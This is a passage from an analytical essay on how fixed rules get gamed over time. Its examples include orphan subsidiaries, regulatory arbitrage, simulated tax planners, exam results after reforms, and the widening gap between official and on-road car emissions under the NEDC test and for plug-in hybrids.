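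One of their examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s. The law required a parent company to include the debts and losses of its subsidiaries in its group accounts, so that investors could see everything that it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital, or if A controlled the composition of B's board of directors. A company could control B and still fail both tests:

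1. A sets up B with two kinds of share, ordinary and preference, in equal amounts.
2. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares. A owns exactly half, which is not more than half.
3. A and the bank each appoint half the directors, so A does not control the composition of the board.
4. Each of A's directors has two votes and each of the bank's has one. On a board of six, A wins every vote by six to three.
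5. B borrows money for a risky venture, and A leaves the debt out of its group accounts.

Suppose A owes £50 million and B, which A controls, borrows £80 million. Together they owe £130 million, but A's accounts show only £50 million. The lower figure could affect A's share price and its managers' bonuses. It could also let A borrow more, because banks often write limits into their loans based on the borrower's accounts.

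McBarnet says that people can use the words of precise rules in this way, as "recipes for avoidance". A planner who reads "more than half" knows that half is safe. A vaguer definition would have left A's lawyers less certain, and uncertainty can make people cautious. Strict enforcement also helped the planners. In the Argyll case of 1981, prosecutors won against directors who had included in their group accounts a company they had not fully acquired, although the directors argued that they controlled it in practice. The government then stated that companies must keep strictly to the definitions. This allowed companies with orphan subsidiaries to argue that the law required them to leave the debts out.

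Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one based on whether the parent exercised control, and refused to spell it out further. Planners responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two companies each took half of a third company and both said that neither controlled it. The economist Vickrey (1939) had made a similar complaint fifty years earlier, writing that the rules and penalties meant to stop Americans from shifting income between years had mostly failed, and had often been too harsh on those they happened to catch.

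These cases are evidence against the idea that people game rules mainly because the rules can't be amended. They also suggest that fixed rules have a small advantage, because each amendment gives planners new wording to exploit, as the change to national insurance did with wine. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is. McBarnet calls creative compliance pervasive among leading companies, and her interviews show in detail how people do it, but they can't show what share of companies did it or how much debt they hid.

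Planners also have little to lose by trying. McBarnet calls creative compliance a kind of "fraud insurance", because a scheme can fail in court without anyone calling it fraud. A scheme might cost £100,000 in fees, save £1 million in tax if it works, and have a 40 per cent chance of surviving a challenge. If it fails, the company pays the tax it would have owed anyway, plus perhaps £50,000 in interest. The company therefore gains £270,000 on average if the scheme is challenged, even though its lawyers expect to lose, and often nobody challenges it.

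McBarnet argues that changing the law will not be enough unless attitudes to law also change. Creative compliance depends on people regarding law as raw material and feeling free to ignore the policy behind it. Tax authorities in Australia and Britain were appealing to people to pay their tax as good citizens, but McBarnet points out that asking for compliance does not reach those who already claim to comply. She wants taxpayers and their advisers to respect a law's purpose as well as its words.

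This argument soon gained some support from the collapse in 2001 of Enron, an American energy company that had kept large debts off its accounts. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?*, finds that the prosecutions may have missed a chance to challenge creative compliance directly, but that the wider reaction did challenge its legitimacy. A change of attitude would matter especially under a fixed rule, because it is one of the few remedies that don't require rewriting the rule. But a company that gives up a lawful saving out of respect for the law's purpose may lose business to a rival that keeps it, and McBarnet offers no evidence that attitudes have changed enough anywhere to stop creative compliance.

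### Regulatory arbitrage and its frictions

Victor Fleischer, an American legal scholar, gave the standard definition in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010): the parties to a deal exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment", restructuring it to lower their regulatory costs without changing its economics too much. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) separates arbitrage between countries from arbitrage between legal categories. Before a strict European privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook used the first kind by changing its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pandora, an internet radio company, used the second kind when it bought an ordinary radio station so that it could claim to be a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

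In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the two prices meet and the opportunity disappears. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that trading does not remove the opportunity in regulatory arbitrage. Suppose regulation adds $1 to the cost of holding a $100 share, but only 50 cents to the cost of holding a derivative contract that pays exactly what the share would pay. The 50-cent difference will remain however much people trade the two, because it comes from the rules. Only a political decision to change the regulation would remove it. If the regulation is a fixed rule, no such decision is possible, and the reward for switching to the derivative lasts as long as the rule does. Banks have used this kind of difference to hold less capital.

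With so many gaps available, it is surprising that companies don't exploit more of them. Fleischer lists five things that restrain them, which Pollman summarises:

- Legal constraints, such as provisions that let officials look at the economic substance of a deal.
- Transaction costs, which include finding a partner, bargaining, and checking that the other side keeps its promises.
- Professional constraints, because lawyers and their firms have reputations to protect.
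- Ethical constraints, where an adviser thinks a lawful scheme is wrong.
- Political costs, since a company that annoys officials may need their approval for its next deal.

Transaction costs are a major constraint on regulatory arbitrage, because a structure that reduces regulatory costs is often worse for business. Fleischer gives the example of a company that would be better run under Delaware law, which makes shareholders' interests easier to protect, but could save tax by incorporating in Bermuda. If Bermuda saves it $5 million a year, the company will move if looser control of its managers costs $3 million, but will stay in Delaware if it costs $6 million, leaving a well-known loophole unused. Fleischer suspects that professional and ethical constraints are almost trivial in practice.

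Pollman adds that a business depends on a degree of public acceptance, which she calls its social licence, and can lose it by gaming the rules too openly. Her main case is Uber, which kept its fares low partly by treating its drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's operating licence. Uber got a shorter licence on appeal the next year, after changing its London leadership and accepting more oversight.

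The case is weaker evidence than it looks. The authority cited public safety and Uber's use elsewhere of software to keep officials from booking rides and gathering evidence, which is much closer to evasion. Uber's treatment of its drivers as contractors was not among the reasons Pollman reports. New York did reduce what Uber gained from that treatment, by setting a minimum wage for drivers that raised their pay by about 23 per cent on average. But that took a new law, which the makers of a fixed rule may be unable to pass. Public disapproval also depends on the public noticing, and although passengers can see a taxi service, few people will ever read the voting rights in an orphan subsidiary.

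### The liberty defence

The judges who sided with the duke were also defending people's ability to plan their lives around the law, which depends on knowing beforehand what it demands. The words of a statute are public, and they are what the legislature voted for. The statute's purpose may be unclear, or a compromise between members who wanted different things. If an official can demand money because an arrangement offends the spirit of a law, people owe whatever the official says the spirit requires. Lord Russell said that the "subject is not taxable by inference or by analogy", meaning that people owe only the tax that the published words impose.

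McBarnet reports that even the chairman of the panel that enforced British accounting standards hesitated to use his broadest powers against something "which Parliament, rightly or wrongly, wrote in".

The reply is that purposes are usually clearer than this. Nobody in the duke's household thought that Allman had retired on a pension, and nobody who set up an orphan subsidiary was unsure why investors wanted to see a group's debts. McBarnet adds that avoiders themselves create much of the uncertainty in the law by studying clear rules to produce doubtful cases, and that they then complain of vagueness when lawmakers turn to broader language. Partnoy thinks that scholars should stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and should ask, among other things, whether the people doing it reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the lighter treatment. A pension saver easily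 passes that test, but a bank that takes half the shares in an orphan subsidiary probably doesn't.

The defence seems right about what officials may compel, but wrong if it is meant to show that avoidance harms nobody. When the duke paid less surtax, the government had to find the money elsewhere or go without it. When a rule is fixed, defenders can't reply, as they can in ordinary politics, that Parliament is free to change the law and taxpayers shouldn't have to do its work for it. But a fixed rule also makes official discretion more dangerous, because if an enforcer misreads the rule's purpose, no legislature can correct the reading by amending the text.

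### Who can afford it

Anyone could brick up a window to reduce their window tax, and a family with one savings account can use the tax relief on it. More elaborate methods require money. A scheme that costs £50,000 in fees and saves 20 per cent of the income passed through it is worthwhile only for someone who can put in more than £250,000. A household that earns £30,000 would spend £50,000 to save £6,000. Fleischer says that the people who game the system are "the rich, sophisticated, well-advised, and politically connected", and that the costs of regulation shift to everyone else.

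Wealth only partly explains who avoids tax, since two people with the same income may differ in skill, advice or nerve. Kopczuk (2001) points out that this weakens the case for redistributing income through tax, because some of the money meant for the poor will go to people who only look poor on their tax returns.

Advisers' fees matter more under a fixed rule than under one that lawmakers keep revising. If a rule may change next year, an adviser who designs a scheme to get around it has to recover the cost quickly, from a few rich clients. If the rule can never change, the adviser can sell the same documents for decades. At a fee of £500, the household on £30,000 would be £5,500 better off.

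## Whether gaming grows or levels off while a rule stays the same

An adviser who sells the same tax scheme for decades will eventually run out of new customers. The government will still lose a lot of money every year, but the annual loss will have stopped growing. The argument that fixed rules must fail holds only if the annual loss keeps growing for as long as the rule lasts.

### Why gaming might grow

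People who study a rule for longer find more of its gaps. *Computer Aided Tax Evasion Policy Analysis* (Rosen, Hemberg and colleagues, 2015) compares tax planning to getting round "no backsies", a children's queueing rule. A child may let a friend in ahead of them but not behind, so the child who grants the favour also waits longer. Two friends can get round this with two permitted moves. The child lets the friend in ahead and steps out of the queue, and the friend then lets the child in ahead. The friend now stands behind the child, which is the result the rule forbids. A drafter who checked each move separately would miss this, and there are many more combinations than moves. Twenty moves make 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three, although most of them achieve nothing.

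People who couldn't have discovered a loophole themselves can copy it from those who did. The American economist Edward Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes a network called CDARS. Federal insurance covers each depositor at each bank only up to a limit. In the 1980s brokers helped rich customers split their money into $100,000 pieces and deposit them at many different banks. A bank that joins CDARS can do this for its customers by swapping the part of a deposit above the limit for smaller deposits from other members, and one customer can get as much as $50 million of cover. More than 3,000 institutions had joined when Kane wrote. Copying can spread a loophole very fast, but the growth must stop once every firm uses it. If one firm starts using a loophole and every user brings in another each year, all the firms in an industry of 1,000 will be using it within ten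 years.

Gaming may also grow because it becomes cheaper. In the mid-1980s, American law kept banks out of much of the insurance and securities business and limited what they could do outside their home states. Kane reasons in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* that such a law works only while getting around it costs a bank more than the bank would earn in the forbidden market. Suppose the cost is $5 million and falls by 10 per cent a year. A bank that could earn $3 million in the forbidden market will start gaming the law in the fifth year, and one that could earn $1 million will start in the sixteenth. Gaming grows for years, even if no one discovers a new way around the law, until every bank that could profit from it has joined in.

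Competition can force reluctant firms to game a rule. Suppose a company makes a profit of 5 per cent on its sales, and its rivals use a loophole that saves them 2 per cent of sales and cut their prices to match. The company must either lose customers or give up two-fifths of its profit. Gaming may also make people less reluctant to game. Kane compares banks to children who learn to keep to the letter of their parents' rules. A child who finds a loophole escapes both the restriction and the guilt, and enjoys feeling clever. But reluctance can return, as it did to some extent after Enron, and once people have none left, its loss can't increase gaming any further.

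New technology, by contrast, can open gaps that the drafters could hardly have guarded against, because the technology did not exist when they wrote the rule. Kane describes computer and telecommunications networks that linked financial firms and let them share offices and services. A law that keeps banks in separate cities and separate lines of business has less effect once they can work together like this. The number of such gaps that will appear has no obvious limit.

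### A model with a stock of loopholes

A simple model shows how much depends on whether new gaps appear. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a rule has 100 loopholes on the day its makers adopt it, and people find each remaining one at a rate h of 0.1 a year, so that a loophole stays hidden for ten years on average. Once people find a loophole they go on using it. After t years the share in use is

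1 − e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. People find nine or ten loopholes in the first year, but only one or two in the twentieth, because few are left.

Now suppose that new gaps also open at a rate g of two a year, and that people find them at the same rate as the old ones. The number in use is then

gt + (100 − g/h)(1 − e^(−ht))

which with these numbers is 2t + 80(1 − e^(−0.1t)). The number of undiscovered loopholes settles at about 20, and from then on people find two a year for ever.

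The last column of the table is based on the original 100 loopholes, with the assumption that five of them cause 80 per cent of the harm. People look hardest where there is most to gain, so the average time to find each of these five is set at two years instead of ten.

| Year | In use, no new gaps | In use, two new gaps a year | Share of harm, if five of the original 100 carry most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
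| 1 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 39 | 41 | 81% |
| 10 | 63 | 71 | 92% |
| 20 | 86 | 109 | 97% |
| 30 | 95 | 136 | 99% |
| 50 | 99 | 179 | nearly 100% |

When a few loopholes cause most of the harm, the rule loses most of its effect early and then looks stable. A flat line in the records can therefore mean that people have already done nearly all the damage they can. If people found large and small loopholes equally quickly, the average loss would follow the same curve as the number of loopholes in use, but luck would matter more. After five years, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that nobody had found any of the five large loopholes, and the next discovery could then cause 16 per cent of the total possible loss.

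The size of new gaps matters more than their number. By year 50, people are using about 80 gaps that did not exist at the start. If each is as small as one of the 95 minor loopholes, together they add only about 17 per cent to the original harm. A single new gap as big as one of the five large ones would add nearly as much. The model overstates the total by adding up the harm from every gap, because someone who already escapes a tax completely gains nothing from a second way to escape it.

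### Exam results after a reform

Exams provide some evidence that gaming levels off while a test stays much the same. *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016), by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, covers more than 1,100 AS and A level units (usually taken at 17 or 18) and 450 GCSE units (taken at about 16). The exams had changed in 2010 and 2011. Scores tend to fall when a new exam is introduced and then climb as teachers get to know it, which looks like the edge of a saw on a graph. Teachers who know an exam well can spend more time on the topics it tests most, skip those it doesn't test, and coach pupils in how to answer.

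Ofqual keeps the share of pupils at each grade steady unless their ability changes, so when pupils get better at a particular exam, they need a higher mark for the same grade. From these marks, Ofqual estimated that results would otherwise have improved by about 2 per cent a year for the first three years and about 0.5 per cent a year after that. Examiners in four subjects also ranked pupils' scripts from different years, and their rankings mostly fitted the same pattern. One exception was the mark for an E at AS and A level, which seemed to rise steadily throughout.

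Gains from familiarity with an exam level off because the exam contains only so much to become familiar with. Ofqual gives an example from American research in which a vocabulary test covers a small selection of words. Pupils who learn those words get impressive scores, though they know hardly any more of the language than before, and once they have learned all the words on the test they can't raise their scores any further.

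The slow rise after the third year is harder to interpret. Ofqual says in its summary, *Investigation into the Sawtooth Effect in GCSEs, AS and A levels*, that it could not separate familiarity with the test from real improvement in the subject. The pupils may have been learning more, but the model also produces a fast start followed by a slow, steady rise when new gaps keep opening. A few years of exam results can't show which explanation is right. Teachers also have far less room for invention than a bank that can set up companies and design new contracts.

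### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane's best-known idea, the regulatory dialectic, is that rules and avoidance drive each other in an endless cycle. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, Kane (2011) describes this cycle using terms associated with the philosopher Hegel. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the thesis of the next round. Avoidance comes quickly, while re-regulation usually takes a long time. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) hypothesizes that bank managers adapt better than their regulators do, and that rapid change in markets and technology lengthens the managers' lead until it can overwhelm the rules.

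Kane says that the game has no stable resting point, but this depends partly on re-regulation, because each new rule gives banks something new to get round. A fixed rule removes re-regulation, so the game would continue only while banks were still finding gaps, or while costs and technology kept changing.

A fixed rule would also change lobbying. Kane thinks skilled lobbyists get many loopholes written into rules from the start. With a fixed rule they have only one chance, but success is worth much more. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a loophole that saves an industry $10 million a year is worth about $43 million if Congress will close it after five years, and $200 million if it lasts for ever. The makers of a fixed rule should therefore expect the heaviest lobbying just before they adopt it.

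American banking in the 1980s comes fairly close to showing what happens without re-regulation. Kane argued that federal authorities had abandoned few of their rules apart from ceilings on interest rates, although many people thought the government had deregulated the industry. Kane said banks could now do most of what the rules prohibited by making small changes to their structure and relabelling their products. This supports the claim that an unamended rule can go on losing force for twenty years. Kane attributes the loss to falling costs, new technology and unstable interest rates, which also supports the view that gaming grows because of changes in a rule's surroundings. The evidence is imperfect because Kane does not measure how much force each rule lost, and the authorities did formally relax some of them.

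### Whether amendments create loopholes

If amendments create loopholes, a fixed rule has an advantage, because it has only the loopholes it began with and those opened by outside changes. The interest-rate ceilings, which limited what banks could pay savers, are an example. Between 1970 and 1973, regulators lifted them for large certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term deposit, to help big banks compete. A saver with $1,000 could not buy a $100,000 certificate, but a money market fund could pool the savings of a hundred such people and buy one. Kane says the change encouraged these funds to draw money away from smaller banks. Regulators might have liked to stop the funds, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised the funds, opposed giving other regulators the power to do so.

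Haste makes the problem worse. In *The Games They Will Play* (2019), Kamin, Gamage and colleagues argue that the sweeping American tax changes of 2017, which Congress passed in a rushed and secretive process, gave well-advised taxpayers new ways to game the system. The law also contained drafting errors that could raise or lower people's taxes haphazardly. A fixed rule can contain such errors too, and they would be permanent, but its makers have to write it only once.

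Amendments can also remove a protection whose purpose people have forgotten. *Loopholes* (Jehiel and Newman, 2009) models employers and others who write contracts without knowing all the ways the people they hire could cheat. Those who observe cheating write contracts that prevent it. But when a contract prevents all cheating, later contract-writers see none and learn little about what would happen without its safeguards, so they may leave out a clause that seems unnecessary. A fixed rule would keep the clause even after everyone had forgotten its purpose.

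These are real advantages, but amendment has to create a great many loopholes before a fixed rule does better. In the model without new gaps from outside, suppose lawmakers close every loophole in use once every ten years, and each amendment opens as many new ones as it closes. Because people still have to find the new loopholes, none are in use just after an amendment. The number reaches 63 just before each amendment, when a fixed rule of the same age would have between 63 and 99 in use, a number that would never fall. If each amendment opens only 30 new loopholes, the number in use just before an amendment eventually settles at 30.

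This comparison overstates the benefit of amending a rule if planners can adapt an old scheme quickly, as British firms did with bonuses paid in wine. Rosen and colleagues mention an American tax shelter called Distressed Asset Debt. After the IRS issued a notice disallowing its benefits, promoters soon created a nearly identical shelter using trusts instead of partnerships. If planners always found a replacement at once, rewriting the rules would achieve very little. Redesigning the scheme would still cost them something, though, and some of their customers might not come back.

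### Simulated tax planners and auditors

Researchers have also used computers to study how tax planning develops when the law stays the same. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) extends a program described in their earlier paper, *Tax non-compliance detection using co-evolution of tax evasion risk and audit likelihood* (2015). The program contains one population of 100 tax schemes and another of 100 audit plans. A scheme is a series of transactions among two taxpayers and three partnerships. An audit plan assigns a weight to each kind of suspicious event, and the weights must add up to one because auditors have limited resources. The program scores each scheme by multiplying the tax loss it produces by one minus the likelihood that it is audited, and scores audit plans the opposite way. It then copies the better schemes and plans, makes random changes to them, and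 repeats this for 100 generations.

The researchers wanted to see whether the program would find a real scheme called iBOB. In their version, a Mr Jones owns nearly all of a hotel through a chain of partnerships.

1. If the partnership that owns the hotel sold it for $200, Jones would owe tax on a gain of $79. His share of the price would be $198, and his share of the cost for tax purposes is $119.
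2. A family trust that Jones controls buys the stake in that partnership. It pays with a promissory note for $198, which it doesn't intend to honour.
3. Tax law then lets the trust raise its share of the hotel's cost to $198.
4. The partnership sells the hotel for $200, and Jones has no gain to pay tax on.

Hemberg and colleagues call this scheme evasion because American law can disregard transactions that have no economic substance. If the law had no such provision, an enforcer who followed the text faithfully would have to accept the scheme.

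When none of the audit plans could detect iBOB, the program found it in 34 of 100 runs, where it took over and the audit weights stopped changing. The researchers expected most of the other runs to reach it given enough time. When auditors could detect iBOB and every other profitable scheme, it never spread. In a third experiment, the researchers forced each audit plan to ignore one kind of event. Planners exploited the blind spot, auditors slowly shifted to it, and planners moved to the new blind spot, so gaming rose and fell without settling.

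A fixed rule with fixed tests is most like the first experiment, in which gaming jumped to its maximum and stayed there. In the third experiment, gaming kept changing under an unchanged tax law, but only because the auditors kept changing their tests, which nobody can do under a fixed rule. The researchers also designed that experiment to produce such swings. The program could use 2,500 different transactions, and so 6.25 million sequences of two. Yet the researchers describe only a few patterns that removed Jones's tax, so millions of combinations can contain very few useful loopholes.

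Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, instead searched a model of actual tax laws, built by translating selected American, European, Dutch, Irish and Bermudan rules into a form that a computer can reason with. The goal was for an imaginary American company with a patent to earn as much as possible after tax in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. The company could create subsidiaries, license the patent to them, or transfer it once. A subsidiary could pay 90 per cent of its revenue in royalties, so one that earned $300 million in Germany could send $270 million elsewhere.

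Every completed plan did the same business in the same four countries, but when the researchers ranked the plans by profit, profits fell in sharp steps, and each step marked a different kind of company structure. If tax law treated all structures alike, the profits would have been nearly the same. A second program searched for what the most profitable plans had in common and found the core of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a famous scheme in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the others. The program's description classified 98.1 per cent of plans correctly, although about one in six of the plans it flagged as high-profit were not.

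The sharp steps fit the assumption that a few loopholes cause most of the harm. But real companies had already used this scheme from about 2000 to 2020, and the researchers knew about it when they chose which laws to include. They also found language models unreliable at translating laws into code, which limited how many rules they could cover. Neither their program nor the one that found iBOB could generate a type of company or asset that its makers had left out, so we can't use the simulations to estimate how often new loopholes appear in a rule.

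## The record of car emission tests and bank capital rules

Car emission tests and bank capital rules give better evidence than simulations because each stayed largely the same for years while researchers measured the results. European officials rated the fuel use of new cars with one laboratory test from the 1990s until 2017. Bank supervisors in most rich countries judged how risky bank lending was with a short table of weights that they agreed on in 1988 and hardly changed until the mid-2000s. Governments eventually replaced both, so neither was permanently fixed, but carmakers and banks had a long time to study them.

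### The old laboratory test for cars

In the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a professional driver drove a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations, once to imitate city driving and once to imitate highway driving. Instruments collected the exhaust, which testers used to calculate the car's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Testers also let the car coast to see how quickly it slowed down, so that they could make the rollers resist the wheels as much as the air and the road would.

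Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, report that carmakers paid the companies that ran their emission tests, and that no rule expressly stopped them from submitting a modified car. Carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to do well at the speeds in the test. Volkswagen went further, into illegal evasion, when it installed software that detected a test and cut a diesel car's nitrogen oxides only while the test lasted.

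The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared official CO2 figures with drivers' fuel records since 2012. The gap is the difference between road emissions and the official figure, as a percentage of the official figure. The table comes from *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), which estimates road emissions using records from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage.

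| Year | Official average, new EU cars (g/km) | Estimated average on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30 per cent over the period, while emissions on the road fell by only 10 per cent. The gap grew as a percentage of official emissions partly because official emissions fell. But if the gap had stayed at 12 grams, it would have grown only from 7 to 10 per cent of official emissions, and it actually reached 44 grams.

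Tietge and colleagues' main estimate is slightly higher, at about 8 per cent in 2001 and 39 per cent in 2017. It combines data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. A later ICCT report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), gives 4 per cent for 2001 and a peak of around 37 per cent in 2016.

The later report takes these figures from Spritmonitor alone, whose users mostly drive their own cars. Tietge and colleagues gave company cars half the weight in their estimate. People who drive company cars have less reason to save fuel and drive more at highway speeds, and the gap for company cars was 42 per cent in 2017, compared with 36 per cent for private cars. Including company cars can explain why the earlier report's estimate differs at the peak, but not in 2001, when its figure from Spritmonitor was 7 per cent. Díaz and colleagues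 also processed the records differently. They assumed that a litre of petrol produces nearly 3 per cent less CO2 than the ICCT had assumed in 2024, which by itself would lower a gap of 7 per cent to about 4. At the peak, the two Spritmonitor figures nearly agree, so other changes must have offset this one. Both reports show the same steep rise.

### Why the gap grew, and why it stopped

Some of the gap had causes other than gaming. Air conditioning and entertainment systems, which became standard, use energy on the road but stay off during the test. Systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still also save more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic.

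But there is strong evidence that gaming caused most of the gap's growth. Independent testers measured more air and road resistance than carmakers had reported. One study cited by Tietge and colleagues attributes more than a third of the gap to these resistance figures, and another attributes more than half of it to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker released a new generation of a model, which gave its engineers a new chance to prepare for the test.

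The test results also came to matter more to carmakers. For about a decade the NEDC supplied the figures on labels and in advertisements, but no European regulation depended directly on fuel consumption. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars, which became law in 2009 and took effect in stages from 2012 to 2015. No maker met the limit in 2007, and Reynaert and Sallee calculate that makers who left their cars unchanged would have owed an average fine of €1,250 per car. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began to tax cars according to their official emissions.

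In the table, the gap grows by about one percentage point a year up to 2007 and about three a year from then until 2015. In the model with a fixed stock of loopholes, growth is fastest at the beginning. Here it sped up when the test was already old. The test had not changed, but changes in the law around it had made passing more valuable. Under a rule whose test and penalties both stayed fixed, the gap might have grown much more slowly.

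After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Tietge and colleagues think that makers may have used up most of the test's flexibilities, as the argument for levelling off predicts, but they give several other possible reasons. Makers had already met the 2015 target and had a few years before the next one, and in 2017 average official emissions did not fall, for the first time on record. Makers may also have held back new models because a new test was coming. After the Volkswagen scandal, people were watching carmakers more closely and buying fewer diesels, which tend to have larger gaps. Tietge and colleagues doubt that any single reason explains the plateau, and a couple of flat years at the end of a test's life can't show that the test had no loopholes left.

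### How buyers can gain from gaming

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap with records from a Dutch company that supplies fuel cards, mostly to people whose employer provides the car and pays for the fuel. Drivers swiped the card at the pump and typed in their mileage. The records cover 66 million fuel station visits by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007, then rose to more than 50 per cent for 2014 models. About 65 per cent of the official improvement in fuel economy since the new policies was false. Tietge and colleagues found a gap of 42 per cent for 2017 using data from the same company, so its exact size is uncertain.

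In Reynaert and Sallee's model, exaggerated ratings can lower the prices car buyers pay, although such ratings are usually assumed to harm buyers. A seller can raise a car's rating either by improving the car or by gaming the test, and some buyers can't tell which it has done. If no regulation depends on the rating, gaming harms buyers because some choose a car they wouldn't have chosen with accurate information, and because the seller can charge more for a car that looks better. But if the seller has to meet a regulation, gaming is a cheap way to do so, and the seller passes some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices.

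To compare these effects, they estimated what European buyers want in a car and simulated a rule that forces makers to lower the average rated fuel use of their cars. Makers who complied honestly had to sell more of their efficient models, which pushed buyers into cars they liked less. Gaming the ratings avoided much of this shift. Over a wide range of assumptions, buyers' gain from prices was roughly ten times their loss from mistaken choices, so gaming left them better off overall even when the ratings misled them. A buyer who spends more on fuel than the label indicated has lost from a mistaken choice only if accurate labels would have led her to buy another car.

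This calculation leaves out the damage that the rule was meant to reduce, as Reynaert and Sallee acknowledge. They add that gaming a well-designed policy can't make society better off. At a cost of $40 per ton of carbon, they value the missing reductions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Governments also lost money because they taxed cars on their official emissions. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimated loss of about €10 billion across 11 countries in 2016.

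Public disapproval is unlikely to restrain this kind of gaming, because car buyers would have little financial reason to object even if they understood it. In the simulations, the regulation roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming when all its rivals were honest.

### The new test and the meters in cars

From September 2017 the EU gradually replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to normal driving. An earlier report also called *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) put the gap for cars from 2018 at 32.7 per cent under the old test and 7.7 per cent under the new one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1 per cent.

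Their figures came from Spritmonitor, and only about 2,700 of the cars were from 2022. In *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the carmakers' association ACEA told Euractiv that such data were not fully representative. It said the only official source was the fuel meters required in new EU cars since 2021, and that these had not yet collected enough data to show a trend.

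Díaz and colleagues have since analysed official meter readings from about 8 million cars. For combustion cars, including hybrids that don't plug in, the gap was 18 per cent in 2021 and 19 per cent in 2023. The gap on Spritmonitor was smaller, at about 12 per cent in 2023, probably because around 60 per cent of new cars in Europe are company cars and few of those appear on the website.

ACEA's objection about the trend was stronger. The readings for 2023 cover only 13 per cent of that year's new combustion cars and may include too many expensive models, so an increase of about one and a half points in two years is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Spritmonitor shows a similar increase over those years but none in 2024. The new test removed most of the old gap. Some of it has since come back, but much more slowly than the NEDC gap grew after 2007.

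Even a slow-growing gap between official and on-road emissions can cancel out most of what a rule achieves. Among new cars with exhaust emissions, the official average fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent. Across all new cars, emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent because makers sold many more battery-electric cars, which have no exhaust emissions to misreport. The limit on each maker's average therefore did reduce emissions, mainly through sales of these cars.

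### Plug-in hybrids and the assumption about charging

The meters show a far larger gap for plug-in hybrids, which have a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine for when it runs down. They emitted 265 per cent more than their official figures in 2021 and 401 per cent more, or about five times as much, in 2023. According to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group T&E, those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test.

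Most of this gap comes from a faulty assumption about how much plug-in owners drive on electricity. A laboratory can measure a plug-in's emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one, but it can't measure how often the owner will charge the car. The test therefore includes a "utility factor", the assumed share of driving done on electricity. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams per kilometre if the utility factor is 75 per cent, but 120 if it is 25 per cent.

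A carmaker that sells plug-in hybrids to reduce its fines, knowing that owners will seldom charge them, is using a loophole. A driver who doesn't plug in a company car isn't gaming the rule, and a maker's test result can be honest even when it is far too low. But makers decide which cars to build and promote, and the formula gives them a reason to choose plug-ins. A maker that misses the EU limit is fined €95 per gram over the limit for every new car it sells. Suppose a maker sells a million cars, a tenth of them plug-ins. Counting each plug-in at 24 grams instead of 145 lowers the maker's average by about 12 grams, which could save it around €1.15 billion in fines.

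The gap between official and on-road emissions may also grow without any change in how people drive. The test assumes that cars with a longer electric range are driven more on electricity, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if owners charge no more often. According to T&E, official emissions from new plug-in hybrids fell by 15 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while their emissions on the road rose by 5 per cent. These figures don't show how much of the wider gap came from larger batteries, heavier cars or different buyers.

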